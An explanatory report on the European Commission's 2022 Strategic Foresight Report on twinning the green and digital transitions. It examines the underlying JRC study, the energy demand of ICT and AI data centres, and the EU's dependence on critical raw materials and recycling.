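# The European Commission's 2022 Strategic Foresight Report on the green and digital transitions

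## What is the report, and how does it expect digital technology to help the climate?

*Twinning the green and digital transitions in the new geopolitical context* is the European Commission's third annual Strategic Foresight Report. The Commission, the European Union's executive, adopted it on 29 June 2022 as COM(2022) 289 and addressed it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments. The report is about two changes that EU policy calls the twin transitions. The green transition is the shift to an economy that adds no net greenhouse gases and does less damage to the environment. The digital transition is the spread of digital technology through business, government and daily life. The Commission uses "twinning" to mean the two transitions' capacity to reinforce each other. The report examines how they could do this up to 2050, what could prevent it,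 and ten areas where the Commission thinks the EU should act.

The report is a Communication, a policy statement that does not legally bind member states or companies. To create binding rules, the Commission has to propose a law, which Parliament and the Council then amend, pass or reject.

Strategic foresight is the organised study of possible futures to inform present policy, rather than an attempt to predict one future. The Commission's yearly foresight reports come before the lawmaking stage. According to the European Commission's press release of the same day, *2022 Strategic Foresight Report* (2022), they inform the priorities in the president's State of the Union address, the Commission's work programme and its multi-year planning. The 2020 edition dealt with resilience, and the 2021 edition with open strategic autonomy, the EU's aim of being able to act alone where it must while staying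 open to trade and cooperation.

By 2022 the EU had goals for both transitions. The European Green Deal of 2019 set out a strategy for climate neutrality by 2050, and the European Climate Law then made that target binding. The Digital Decade Compass set digital targets for 2030. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, four months before the Communication appeared, gave the green goals a second purpose, which was to reduce the use of Russian gas. The European Commission calculated that its pending package of climate laws, Fit for 55, would cut the EU's gas consumption by 30% by 2030 if governments carried it out in full. It expected the war to speed up the move away from fossil fuels, but acknowledged that defence spending might reduce the money available for it.

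### Why the two transitions differ

Most of the report's analysis rests on a longer study published the same day, *Towards a green and digital future* (2022), by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service. Stefan Muench and five co-authors wrote it in close contact with the Commission's foresight team. The study begins by contrasting the two transitions.

The 2022 Strategic Foresight Report argues that the green transition will not happen by itself. Investors follow market prices, which leave out the long-term costs of pollution, so governments and voters have to push for it. Companies, most of them based outside the EU, already drive the digital transition because better electronics and growing demand from users make it profitable. Policy therefore has to create momentum for the green transition and steer the momentum that the digital transition already has.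 Left to the market, a firm that writes route-planning software will sell it to a fuel distributor as readily as to a bus company.

The contrast is slightly overstated, because part of the green transition is now commercially driven too. The JRC study itself calls wind and solar power the "workhorses" of the energy transition because they can be the cheapest way to generate electricity. The contrast holds better for buildings. About three quarters of the EU's building stock is energy-inefficient, and owners renovate only 0.4% to 1.2% of those buildings each year.

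The climate think tank E3G, in *Recasting the twin green and digital transitions as one integrated challenge*, traces the habit of pairing the two transitions to the way Ursula von der Leyen divided up her Commission. She gave digital policy to Margrethe Vestager and the Green Deal to Frans Timmermans. E3G reads the pairing as a signal that the two politicians mattered equally, while separate teams went on running each agenda. The JRC authors warn against that separation.

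### Working backwards from 2050

The study took eight months. The team reviewed the literature, consulted experts throughout, and checked the results in eleven workshops with people from universities, civil society, public administration and industry. More than 200 people took part.

Its central technique is backcasting, which means choosing a future goal and working backwards to the steps that would reach it, rather than projecting forward from present conditions. The goal here is a climate-neutral Europe in 2050. For each of five high-emitting sectors, experts placed green technologies on a timeline (before 2030, in the 2030s, or in the 2040s) according to when each might reach the market. The JRC calls these dates approximate.

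Ten case studies, two per sector, then describe specific combinations of green and digital technology. Each explains how the combination works, what obstacles it faces and how it would affect the environment, the economy and society, then ends with a short description of a 2050 in which it has succeeded. In the environmental monitoring case, shoppers see an environmental score when they buy food, and a person looking out of the window sees live air-pollution data through an augmented-reality device. The authors derived fourteen requirements for success from the obstacles in the ten cases, including privacy, common technical standards and a workforce with the right skills. They say they do not assess how likely success is.

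The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), the EU's advisory body of employers, workers and civil society, objected to this way of looking at the future. The committee adopted its opinion on the Communication, *Strategic foresight 2022* (2023), on 22 March 2023 by 204 votes to none, with three abstentions. It argued that the Communication describes the future the Commission wants and the resources needed to get there "without addressing the risks and threats in sufficient depth". It asked for scenarios in which the EU misses its objectives, especially because of shortages of raw materials or water.

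Backcasting can meet part of this complaint, because working backwards from a goal is a good way to find out what has to be in place first. The JRC study has a long table of possible obstacles, including households too poor to benefit, users unwilling to share their data, systems that cannot exchange information, and efficiency gains that people spend on extra consumption. Someone who read only the much shorter Communication could miss how much attention the study gives to these obstacles.

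The method cannot estimate the odds of failure or describe what would happen then. If five of the ten solutions came to nothing, a backcast could not show how far the EU would fall short or which of the other five would have to do more, because every path in it is built to end at the goal. In their conclusion, the JRC authors recommend a scenario analysis of unexpected developments and note that it was outside the scope of the study. Nearly nine months later, the committee was asking for the same analysis. Its absence is odd in a foresight report, since comparing several possible futures is much of what separates foresight from ordinary planning.

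### Five functions in five sectors

The Communication and the study cover the same five sectors. According to the European Commission, energy supply produced 27% of the EU's greenhouse gas emissions in 2019, domestic transport 23%, industry 21%, homes and commercial buildings 12%, and agriculture 11%. The JRC groups the ways digital technology might help these sectors into five functions: monitoring and tracking, simulation and forecasting, virtualisation, systems management, and communication. The functions overlap, and most sectors could use all of them, but the study's summary illustrates each with a different sector.

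For energy, the example is communication. The output of wind and solar plants changes with the weather, but supply and demand on a grid must match constantly. Sensors and satellite data improve forecasts of how much power will arrive, and smart meters record how much people are using. The grid can then signal a low price when wind is plentiful and a high price when it is scarce, and an electric car can wait for the low price before charging. When demand adjusts like this, a grid can absorb more renewable power and needs less back-up generation. One JRC case study describes possible self-organised local grids, in which neighbours would trade electricity without a central operator. According to the study, operators have so far built small local grids only where they had no other option, because the extra resilience costs more.

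In transport, simulation and forecasting can be done with a digital twin, a virtual copy of a real object or system that is updated with live data. With a digital twin of a city's traffic, planners could test a new street layout before building it, and traffic managers could reroute vehicles before a jam forms. Less congestion means less fuel burned. The JRC says the technology is at an early stage. It also notes that digital twins often assume stable links between cause and effect, but people change their behaviour when the roads change, and more computing power may not solve that problem.

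In industry, monitoring and tracking means that a part carries a digital record of what it is made of and where it has been. A recycler who can look up the alloy in a scrapped component can keep it apart from other metals and sell it for a similar use, and a maintenance crew can repair a machine before it fails. Both reduce the need for new material, which takes a great deal of energy to make. The JRC study cites research in which a circular economy, one that keeps materials in use, lowers greenhouse gas emissions by up to 70%. That figure is for a complete reorganisation of production and consumption, and the study does not estimate how much of it tracking would deliver. According to the study, heavy industries have cut their emissions by 15% to 30% over the last thirty years, mostly through energy efficiency, and further efficiency measures are likely to add little. The large cuts have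 to come from new processes, such as making steel with hydrogen.

For buildings, the example is virtualisation, which means replacing a physical activity with a digital one. Online meetings and shopping reduce the need for offices and shops, and booking platforms let several organisations share the space that remains. The JRC puts the savings at roughly 2 megawatt-hours of construction energy for each square metre that is not built, and another 250 kilowatt-hours a year for each square metre of non-residential space that does not have to be heated, cooled and lit. For an office of 1,000 square metres, that comes to 2,000 megawatt-hours once and 250 every year after, so eight years of avoided operation save as much energy as avoiding the construction. The study does not estimate how many square metres digital tools would make unnecessary. It does report that floor area per person in Europe's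 homes has been growing, and that people who work from home may want an extra room.

### Smart farming

Agriculture is an example of systems management, which means using live data to run a complicated operation. It is also the sector where the study comes closest to giving an upper limit for the benefit.

Sensors in the soil record moisture, and other devices track the health of plants and animals. Software combines these readings with weather forecasts and public environmental data, then recommends what to do in each part of a field. The farmer can act on the advice or let autonomous machines do so, such as an irrigation system that opens its own valves or a drone that sprays only the plants that need it. The farm then uses less water, pesticide, fertiliser and energy to grow the same crop. Using less fertiliser helps the climate most, because making it takes a lot of energy and soils release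 nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas, after farmers spread it.

Efficiency improvements in intensive agriculture might cut CO2 by no more than 10% by 2050, according to a footnote in the JRC study that cites the Institute for European Environmental Policy. The study also puts agriculture at 10% of the EU's greenhouse gas emissions. If "CO2" means all greenhouse gases, and if every farm reached the limit, the saving would be about 1% of the EU's total. If it means carbon dioxide alone, the saving would be far smaller, because methane and nitrous oxide make up more than 90% of the sector's emissions. Lower emissions at fertiliser factories would add to the saving, though they count under industry.

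Some farms may also be unable to adopt these systems. Developers designed most of them for large, mechanised farms with standard processes, and the mixed farms that the EU would like to encourage are harder to automate. Many farmers cannot afford the equipment. Rural areas often lack fast mobile internet, and farmers who rent the service instead of buying the machines may lose control of their data. The JRC found that fully digital farms were still mostly pilot projects. In the same study, the JRC says that switching from animal to alternative proteins could bring a "substantial" cut in the food sector's emissions, which depends mainly on what people are willing to eat.

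Precision farming can still be worthwhile, because using less fertiliser and pesticide is good for rivers and insects whatever it does for the climate. But the 10% limit matters when interpreting the Communication, which states that digital sensing and satellite services "could reduce" the use of water, pesticides, fertilisers and energy without mentioning the limit. The European Economic and Social Committee singled out the agriculture section for praise because it specifies what the EU should do, but that section, like the others, does not state how much the tools would achieve.

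### How firm are the claims?

The Communication usually uses "could" when it describes benefits. In the paragraph that opens its case for digital technology, five of the nine sentences use the word, and none contains a figure. The sector chapters give many figures for problems, targets and demand, but none for the savings from a digital tool. For example, road passenger transport in the EU will grow by about 21% between 2015 and 2050, and road freight by 45%. Industry has to cut its CO2 emissions by 23% between 2015 and 2030, and buildings account for 40% of energy consumption.

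The hedging is reasonable, since many of the technologies were prototypes in 2022 and a precise estimate for 2050 would have implied too much certainty. But a policymaker with a limited budget could not use the Communication to choose between smart meters and digital twins, or to compare the savings with the electricity the technology consumes.

The JRC study includes some figures that the Communication leaves out. It cites a McKinsey Global Institute estimate that digital services in cities could reduce commuting by 15% to 20% and greenhouse gas emissions by 10% to 15%. It also cites a simulation of mobility-as-a-service, in which a traveller plans and pays for a whole journey by train, bus, taxi or rented bicycle through one app. CO2 emissions fell by more than half in the simulation, which assumed that the service completely replaced private cars. The result is better read as an upper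 limit than as a forecast, because Europeans make over 70% of their passenger journeys by car and the JRC sees potential for such services mainly in cities.

The European Economic and Social Committee asked the Commission to be more explicit about the energy savings from going digital, for instance from giving up paper, in order to win over the public. In the same opinion, it asked for a clearer account of the risks. The two requests are connected, since anyone who wants to know what would be lost if the plan failed needs to know how much it was expected to save.

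### Artificial intelligence as a tool

The Communication came out five months before ChatGPT, and it treats artificial intelligence (AI) as one of several useful technologies, alongside blockchain, quantum computing and satellites. Most of the climate uses it describes for AI are in transport. The European Commission expects AI to help manage traffic so that vehicles burn less fuel, and to run the combined travel services just described, where it can search for the best route and adjust prices to demand. The Commission also suggests that communication networks run with AI might use less energy and, outside the climate argument, that AI could assist policymaking.

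The JRC study adds more specific uses, such as recognising plant diseases and learning a household's heating habits. The most ambitious is the search for new materials. Developing an advanced material by conventional methods takes 10 to 30 years, and machine learning could shorten that by picking out promising candidates among a very large number before anyone makes them in a laboratory. A cement that needs less clinker, the ingredient responsible for most of cement's emissions, would be very valuable. According to the study's materials case study, running AI takes substantial energy, which reduces the benefit.

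AI also appears as a European weakness. In its chapter on geopolitics, the European Commission writes that limited capacity in some widely used technologies weakens the EU's position, citing McKinsey Global Institute figures in endnote 43. The United States captured 40% of AI funding, Asia (including China) 32% and Europe 12%, though the endnote does not give the years for these shares. Europe had 11% of external funding in 5G, against nearly 60% for China, and none of the top quantum computing companies was in the EU.

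These shares have little direct bearing on the climate argument, because a bus operator in Lyon can cut its fuel use just as well with routing software from California as with software from Munich. Ownership of the software matters for the EU's autonomy, because a supplier can raise its prices and a foreign government can restrict exports.

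## How much energy does digital technology use, and did the report foresee AI's demand?

Making and running digital tools uses electricity, which must be subtracted from any energy they save. The European Commission estimates in the Communication that information and communications technology (ICT), meaning user devices, networks and data centres, accounts for 5–9% of the world's electricity use and around 3% of its greenhouse gas emissions. The Commission expects ICT's electricity use to keep growing. An endnote gives a forecast by Anders Andrae, a researcher at the equipment maker Huawei, in which it rises 61%, from 1,988 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2020 to 3,200 TWh in 2030, or about 4.9% a year.

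### Checking the two percentages

The Commission cites one article for both percentages, *The real climate and transformative impact of ICT* (2021). In it, Freitag, Berners-Lee and colleagues compared the estimates of three research groups and questioned the groups' lead authors about their assumptions. Freitag's team concluded that ICT caused 1.8% to 2.8% of global emissions in 2020, or 2.1% to 3.9% with the full supply chain included. "Around 3%" is a fair reading of the wider range.

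The electricity figure has no such support. The main text of the article gives no share of electricity for ICT as a whole, and Freitag and colleagues explain that they studied emissions instead because emissions drive climate change. The 5–9% range had already appeared in *Supporting the green transition*, a European Commission factsheet from February 2020, nineteen months before the article came out. The Commission seems to have reused its older figure and attached a newer citation to it. Whether the figure is right depends on which devices it covers, and readers cannot find that out by following the reference.

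### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of digital technology's share of world electricity use depend most on whether they include televisions. GSMA's *Frequently asked questions*, from the mobile operators' trade body, puts ICT's electricity use in 2020 at about 920 TWh, or 4% of the world total. That excludes televisions, games consoles and other media equipment, which use roughly another 3% according to GSMA's *Climate FAQs*. The combined 7% is the middle of the Commission's 5–9% range. ITU's *Turning digital technology innovation into climate action*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, reports a similar gap, with 3.6% for ICT alone and about 8% for a "wider ICT ecosystem". The Commission's range is therefore reasonable for a broad definition of digital technology, but too high for one limited to devices, networks and data centres.

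Andrae's starting point of 1,988 TWh is more than double the GSMA's figure for the same year. If 920 TWh is 4% of the world's electricity, 1,988 TWh is almost 9%. His earlier forecasts were also high. According to Data Center Dynamics, he has lowered his 2015 predictions, though people still quote the original ones.

Estimates also differ in how they treat manufacture. Making the equipment causes about 23% of ICT's total footprint, but about half the footprint of user devices, since people replace phones often and leave them idle for much of the day. Estimates that count only the electricity used to run the equipment leave this out. Even studies that include manufacture usually omit part of the supply chain. They might count the chip factory but not the companies that supply its suppliers. Freitag and colleagues added the missing part using economy-wide data on trade between industries, which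 raised their range to 2.1–3.9%.

Estimates of ICT's share of emissions also depend on the global total used. The Joint Research Centre, citing a 2018 paper by Lotfi Belkhir and Ahmed Elmeligi, puts ICT at 3.0% to 3.6% of global greenhouse gas emissions in 2020. Freitag and colleagues take 1.9% to 2.3% from the same paper. The difference is probably because the higher range was calculated from a total for carbon dioxide alone. Belkhir and Elmeligi's average estimate for ICT is about 1.2 billion tonnes, which is 2.1% of the roughly 57 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases implied by Freitag and colleagues' percentages. For it to be 3.3%, the middle of the Joint Research Centre's range, the total would have to be about 37 billion tonnes, which is close to the world's carbon dioxide emissions.

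Jens Malmodin, who works for the network supplier Ericsson, has the best data because he uses recent measurements from companies. These data are also the hardest to check, since he obtained some of them under confidentiality agreements. Belkhir and Elmeligi used public sources, but some date from 2008, which is very old for this industry. Freitag and colleagues decided they could not rank the studies on method alone.

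The Commission admits in the Communication that estimates of digital technology's footprint vary widely because there is no agreed way to measure it, and it proposes an EU framework for doing so. Thierry Breton likewise wrote in a reply to the European Parliament (*Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*) that estimates "vary vastly", from 2% to 3.8% of emissions.

### Ten years of nearly flat demand

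According to the Joint Research Centre (JRC) study, internet traffic rose by 419% between 2015 and 2021 while the world's data centres continued to use around 200 TWh a year, a finding the Commission left out of the Communication. Energy use per unit of traffic therefore fell by about 81%. The JRC concluded that a growing data economy does not necessarily use more energy.

Eric Masanet and colleagues, whose research Freitag and colleagues discuss, found much the same over a longer period. Data centres used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, although their computing output rose by 550%. Operators moved work into very large centres, improved cooling and ran several customers' programs on one machine where each had previously needed its own.

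This was the strongest evidence available in 2022 that digital technology could grow without a matching rise in energy use, and it is hard to reconcile with the Communication's statement that studies show ICT's consumption "will continue to grow". Including it would have given policymakers a more accurate picture of how uncertain the trend was. But it would have been a poor guide to the next few years, because demand was rising again at about the time the JRC described it as stable. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, later estimated that data centres used between 240 and 340 TWh in 2022, not counting cryptocurrency.

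### Rebound effects

A rebound effect is extra consumption that results from better efficiency and cancels some or all of the saving. Suppose a new chip cuts the energy used per task by 30%, and people respond to the lower cost by running 50% more tasks. Total energy use is then 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times what it was, a rise of 5%. In this example, total energy use rises whenever the number of tasks grows by more than about 43%.

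When efficiency gains cause total use to rise, economists call it the Jevons paradox. Freitag and colleagues suspect that it applies to ICT, because the sector's emissions have grown for decades while its equipment became far more efficient. They acknowledge that nobody has proved it. Energy use in data centres stayed flat for a decade, which counts against the paradox in that part of the sector. The growth in emissions is also weak evidence that efficiency caused it, since people might have bought more computers anyway.

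Rebounds can also happen outside the digital sector. Booking flights online made flying easier. Video traffic and emissions from flights rose together until the pandemic, even though video calls were supposed to replace business travel. A video call saves fuel only if it replaces a trip. The JRC gives the example of electric car owners who drive more because each kilometre costs less.

The two groups of researchers disagree about how to deal with rebound effects. The Joint Research Centre recommends raising awareness, better governance and markets that charge for environmental damage. Freitag and colleagues think only a binding limit, such as a carbon cap or a high enough carbon price, would rule rebounds out. Under a cap, they would accept a rise in ICT's share of emissions, because any growth in computing would have to displace emissions elsewhere. In its passage on ICT, the Commission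 mentions rebound effects only as one reason the footprint is hard to measure.

### What the Communication lists as drivers of demand

The Commission expected ICT's electricity use to grow because of consumer devices, networks, data centres and crypto assets. It also expected growth from online platforms, search engines, music and video streaming, and virtual reality "such as the metaverse", the shared virtual worlds that technology companies were then promoting. It did not list AI as a source of growth, and mentioned it two sentences later only to suggest that AI-run networks might save energy.

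Some items on the list were well founded. Bitcoin alone used an estimated 68.7 TWh in 2020, about a third as much as all the world's data centres. The list also in a sense covered AI's consumption, since AI runs in data centres, which the Commission did name. But it named virtual reality and not AI itself, so anyone using it to decide what to watch would have looked at virtual reality first.

### Demand since 2022

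Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the summary of a report from April 2026. Their use grew by 17% that year, while global electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The IEA projects that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of global electricity. They alone would then use slightly more than the GSMA's figure for the entire ICT sector in 2020.

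The projection has barely changed since the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* gave 945 TWh in April 2025, even though technology companies have greatly increased their spending. Shortages of grid connections, gas turbines and memory chips limit how fast they can build. The agency sees more room for faster growth after 2030, once suppliers catch up.

AI accounts for much of the increase. Consumption by data centres that specialise in AI grew by 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030. Total data centre consumption grew by 17% in 2025, so if other data centres did not reduce their consumption, the specialised ones used at most about 44% of the total that year. By the same reasoning, their share in 2030 would be no more than about two thirds. These upper limits are only approximate for AI itself, since ordinary data centres run some AI too.

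The energy needed for a given AI task has dropped at least tenfold each year. If simple AI text queries replaced all conventional internet searches, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres consume. But people increasingly use AI for video generation, long chains of reasoning and multi-step agent tasks, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short text answer. If energy per task falls to a tenth and total energy use still rises by half, AI is doing the equivalent of fifteen times as many of the original tasks.

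The IEA's newest outlook, *World Energy Outlook 2026*, projects the same trend. Euronews reported it in November in *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), and Niall Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) takes its emissions forecast from the same outlook. If electricity use doubles and emissions rise by only 70%, each unit of electricity must cause about 15% less carbon dioxide than it does now, so cleaner power would slow the growth in emissions but not stop it.

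World averages are a poor guide to the strain on a particular grid. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reported that the United States, Europe and China together account for about 85% of data centre consumption. Within the EU, demand is concentrated in a few countries. The IEA cites one projection that Danish data centres will use six times as much energy by 2030 and take almost 15% of the country's electricity, five times the share expected worldwide.

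### What could the Commission have known in June 2022?

The Commission could not have known how much AI's energy demand would grow. ChatGPT did not yet exist, data centre energy demand had looked flat for a decade, and the published figures for AI were close to useless for forecasting. Freitag and colleagues quote one estimate that training a single language model emitted 284 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, some 63,000 times the figure of about 4.5 kilograms that a reply gave for a typical training run.

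But the article the Commission cited for its own percentages did warn that AI could sharply increase ICT's emissions. Freitag and colleagues list AI and data science together as one of three trends that could do so, alongside blockchain and the internet of things. They report that the computation used for the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. AI might not level off as smartphone use could, they explain, because software can run in the background without anyone watching, while a person has only so many hours a day to look at a screen. They also cite Masanet's caution that efficiency gains could absorb one more doubling of demand for computing from its 2018 level, after which energy use would climb quickly.

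Leaving AI off the list was an understandable mistake, but an avoidable one. The JRC's own study mentions that AI takes substantial energy to run, and adding one word to the list would have corrected the omission.

The Andrae forecast may have left enough room for AI by accident. The Carbon Trust's *Information and Communications Technology (ICT)* reports that data centre demand grew by 54% between 2020 and 2024. Together with the IEA's figure for 2025, that implies demand of about 270 TWh in 2020, so the rise to 950 TWh would add about 680 TWh over the decade. Andrae expected the whole of ICT to add 1,212 TWh. His baseline looks too high, but the amount of growth he predicted no longer looks excessive. A government that had planned for an extra 1,200 TWh worldwide would have been better prepared than one that had assumed demand would stay flat, even if it was wrong about what would use the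 electricity.

### Water and electronic waste

The Commission notes that cooling data centres and making chips will both require more water, but it gives no figure. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, says researchers have paid relatively little attention to the subject, so a good estimate may not have been available.

The European Commission warns that the world could produce 75 million tonnes of electronic waste (discarded products with a plug or battery) a year by 2030. It then states that "in the EU" only 17.4% is properly treated and recycled, while the amount grows by 2.5 million tonnes annually. The growth figure makes sense only for the world, because ten years of such growth comes to 25 million tonnes, a third of the global total for 2030 and far too much for the EU alone. The 17.4% is probably a global rate too, since the Commission presents it as a share of the same global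 waste and cites the *Global E-waste Monitor* of 2020 in an endnote to the passage. It is therefore not a reliable measure of how well the EU recycles.

Longer-lasting devices would reduce waste and emissions. About 80% of a smartphone's lifetime climate impact comes from manufacturing, according to UNCTAD. A new phone that uses half the electricity saves at most a tenth of the old one's footprint, but manufacturing it produces most of that footprint again. The Commission recognised this problem with 5G and 6G, whose full benefits require people to replace working equipment.

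### Can efficiency reduce the total?

The Commission warns that wider use of digital technology will increase energy consumption "unless digital technologies are made more energy-efficient". It adds that the habits of businesses and citizens also matter, although the warning by itself makes efficiency sound sufficient.

The European Environment Agency (EEA) takes a different view in a later briefing on the twin transitions. It argues that efficiency gains alone are unlikely to reduce total resource use and emissions, because of rebound effects and the growing footprint of digital technology. It wants "sufficiency-oriented" policies, which limit demand directly instead of only reducing the energy needed for each use. The recent figures for AI fit this argument, since total consumption rose by half in a year of exceptional efficiency gains. However, they do not show how much of the rise was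 a rebound, because AI systems also became more capable, which would have increased demand anyway.

Energy savings elsewhere in the economy could still outweigh what the technology consumes. The IEA estimates that known uses of AI could save 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption, if companies overcome the obstacles to adopting them. But it also calculates, in the same report, that faster economic growth due to AI could raise global energy demand by 1% to 4% in that year. The two percentages use slightly different measures of energy, but they are close enough that the added demand could cancel the savings.

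The EEA accepts that the benefits of digital technology can outweigh its environmental harm where incentives favour tools with a clear ecological purpose. But evidence from Public Sector Tech Watch, which tracks public bodies' use of new technology, suggests that only a limited share of their digital projects so far have environmental protection as an explicit aim.

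## How far do the two transitions depend on imported raw materials?

Digital and green technologies need metals, and the EU produces little of the metal it needs. Lithium, nickel and cobalt go into batteries, and copper and aluminium into power grids. Neodymium is used in the strong magnets in electric motors and wind turbines. Electronics manufacturers use it too, along with palladium and tantalum. Laptops and electric cars both need lithium batteries, so the two transitions compete for some of the same supplies.

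The EU calls a raw material critical if it is economically important and its supply is at high risk. The European Commission estimates that EU production makes up only 4% of the global supply chain for the critical raw materials in digital equipment. It puts China's share of the world's neodymium at 86%, Russia's share of palladium at 40% and the Democratic Republic of the Congo's share of tantalum at 33%. Chile has 40% of the world's lithium deposits, and China has 45% of the refining facilities. The Commission writes that the EU depends on foreign suppliers for several critical materials even more than it depends on Russia for fossil fuels. Replacing Russian gas with batteries and wind turbines could therefore reduce the EU's dependence on Russia but increase its dependence on suppliers of these materials.

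Dependence on imported raw materials differs from dependence on imported fuel. A power station burns gas continuously, so a long cut-off leads to shortages once storage runs out, whereas an electric car keeps using the lithium already in its battery. If lithium imports stopped, factories would have to stop making new batteries, which would slow the transition and hurt manufacturers, but cars and turbines already in use would keep working.

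### Why refining matters as much as mining

Lithium ore has to be refined before a battery factory can use it, and whoever owns the refineries can restrict supply even of metals mined elsewhere. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines more cobalt than any other country, for example, but China refines the most. A new European mine would do little for the EU's autonomy if its ore had to go to China for processing.

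The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, reports in *Critical raw materials for the energy transition* (2026) that boron is the only strategic material for which a single non-EU country supplies more than 65% of the EU's needs at the mining stage. At the processing stage, lithium, magnesium, gallium and the rare earths used in magnets all exceed that level. China supplies 97% of the EU's magnesium, 71% of its gallium and between 69% and 77% of each magnet rare earth. The EU's processed lithium comes mostly from Chile (79%), so the Communication's figure for Chinese refining is a better guide to the world market than to the EU's own purchases.

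Refining will be hard to bring back to Europe. Rare earths are among the most difficult metals to process, China has led the technology for decades, and the EU processes none. Refineries and smelters also use a great deal of energy, which costs more in Europe than in most competing regions. The European Court of Auditors calculated that the EU lost about half of its primary aluminium capacity between 2019 and 2023.

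### The projections for lithium and cobalt

The Commission states in the Communication that the EU's clean energy goals will require a 3,500% increase in the use of lithium and a 330% increase in cobalt, but gives no start or end year for either. Both figures come from *Metals for Clean Energy* (Gregoir and van Acker, 2022), a study by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium that the metal producers' association Eurometaux commissioned. The study compares Europe's consumption in 2020 with its likely needs in 2050.

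The study's text puts new demand at "up to 3500% of" Europe's present lithium consumption, which could mean either a total of 35 times today's use or an addition of that size. Its chart shows an addition, with consumption rising from 23,000 to 861,000 tonnes, measured as lithium carbonate. That is about 37 times as much, or an increase of roughly 3,640%. Eurometaux's press release for the study, *Study quantifies metal supplies needed to reach EU's climate neutrality goal*, also presents its percentages as increases "on top of today's use". The Commission's wording is therefore correct.

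The 3,500% figure is slightly lower than the full increase because it covers only lithium for clean energy. The gap is larger for cobalt, whose total consumption would rise by about 426%, from 18,400 to 96,700 tonnes, with clean energy accounting for 330 percentage points of that increase. The Commission was writing about clean energy, so it chose the right figure, but anyone planning Europe's cobalt supply would need the larger one.

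"Europe" in the study includes Norway, Iceland, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Gregoir and van Acker count the metal that European factories would buy if Europe's battery-making plans succeed, but not the metal inside imported products. Europe made few batteries in 2020, which is partly why the percentage for lithium is so large. If the plans failed and Europeans bought Chinese batteries instead, the lithium figure would be much smaller, though Europe would be no less dependent on imports.

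The researchers warn that changes in battery chemistry could also alter the projections. The cobalt figure looks especially uncertain, since the Commission lists cobalt-free batteries among the technologies it hopes for. The researchers expect a shortage of mines around 2030, when global demand for lithium could exceed the output of all known projects by 56%, but they do not expect the world to run out of any of these metals.

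### What recycling can do, and when

The European Commission cites estimates from the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, that recycled batteries could supply 52% of the lithium, 49% of the nickel and 58% of the cobalt the EU needs for electric transport by 2050. Gregoir and van Acker give a similar range of 45% to 77% for Europe's battery metals. They expect large numbers of electric car batteries to wear out only after 2035, and recycling to become a major source for most metals only after 2040.

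The delay before batteries can be recycled matters because demand is growing so fast. A 37-fold rise over 30 years means growth of about 13% a year, so Europe would use about six times as much lithium in any year as it did 15 years earlier. If every battery lasted 15 years and recyclers recovered all its lithium, old batteries could supply only about 16% of the lithium that new ones need. Recycling could supply half only if demand no more than doubled over a battery's lifetime.

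The EU recycles almost no lithium, but 55% of its copper supply comes from recycling because copper is plentiful and easy to recover. When recyclers shred a product, they often lose the small amounts of valuable metal in it, such as palladium in electronics and rare earths in electric motors. The European Court of Auditors found that most EU targets count the total weight of waste, so recyclers have no incentive to recover these metals. The EU's Batteries Regulation avoids this problem by setting separate targets for lithium, cobalt and nickel, with deadlines between 2026 and 2032.

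Euromines, the European mining industry's trade body, responded to the Communication by arguing that recycling, which it thought could reach 30% to 40% by 2030, would not be enough. Its members would profit from new mines, and Eurometaux also has an interest in the KU Leuven study. But the argument about timing does not depend on either group, because batteries can't be recycled while they are still in cars. It is a good argument for mining more metal until about 2040, though not necessarily in Europe.

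### Objections to new mines

Mining can pollute water, damage habitats and leave large amounts of waste. *EU's twin transition in crisis*, by Andreea Belu and Becky Kazansky for EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, describes a 2024 workshop with 20 technologists, researchers and campaigners. Most participants agreed that the harm from green technologies, including harm from mining, falls on marginalised communities and poorer countries, which did least to cause climate change. Belu and Kazansky call this "green extractivism" and point to campaigns against lithium mining in Serbia and other mining in Chile.

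Local opposition has a large effect on mining in the EU. Almost half of EU governments told the European Court of Auditors that environmental and social concerns were the main obstacle to more mining at home. The article does not measure the damage from any particular mine.

Euromines replies that European mines have the highest environmental standards. Blocking a mine in Portugal does not reduce the demand for lithium, and the metal may come from a country with weaker rules. Belu and Kazansky would answer that Europe should consume less. They have a point about transport, which accounts for 60% of the metal demand that Gregoir and van Acker analysed. Shared vehicles could reduce that demand considerably, but Gregoir and van Acker left the effect out of their projections because they found no reliable scenarios for it.

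### The third area for action

The supply of critical raw materials is the third of the Communication's ten areas for action. The European Commission wants the EU to monitor world markets for signs of disruption and, where appropriate, to stockpile materials and buy them jointly. It recommends partnerships with mineral-rich countries, especially "likeminded ones", and more mining and processing in the EU, with faster permits. It also proposes targets for waste collection, recycling efficiency and the share of recycled material in new products. The Commission expects recycling and longer-lasting products to reduce dependence after 2035, which is consistent with the KU Leuven timetable.

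Faster permits can shorten only part of the time it takes to open a mine. According to the European Court of Auditors, opening one in the EU typically takes 10 to 15 years, of which the permit usually takes between three months and three years. Exploration, finance and construction take up the rest. In Sweden the environmental permit alone can take three to seven years, so faster permits could save more time there.

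### The Critical Raw Materials Act

The Communication set no numerical benchmarks for any of this. The Critical Raw Materials Act, in force since 2024, set benchmarks for 2030 covering 17 "strategic" materials, which the EU selected from 34 critical ones for their importance to green, digital, defence and space technologies. The table compares these benchmarks with the auditors' estimates of the EU's position, which are based mostly on data from 2016 to 2020.

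| | Benchmark for 2030 | Estimated position |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | At least 10% of EU consumption | 8% |
| Processing | At least 40% of EU consumption | 24% |
| Recycling | At least 25% of EU consumption | 12% |
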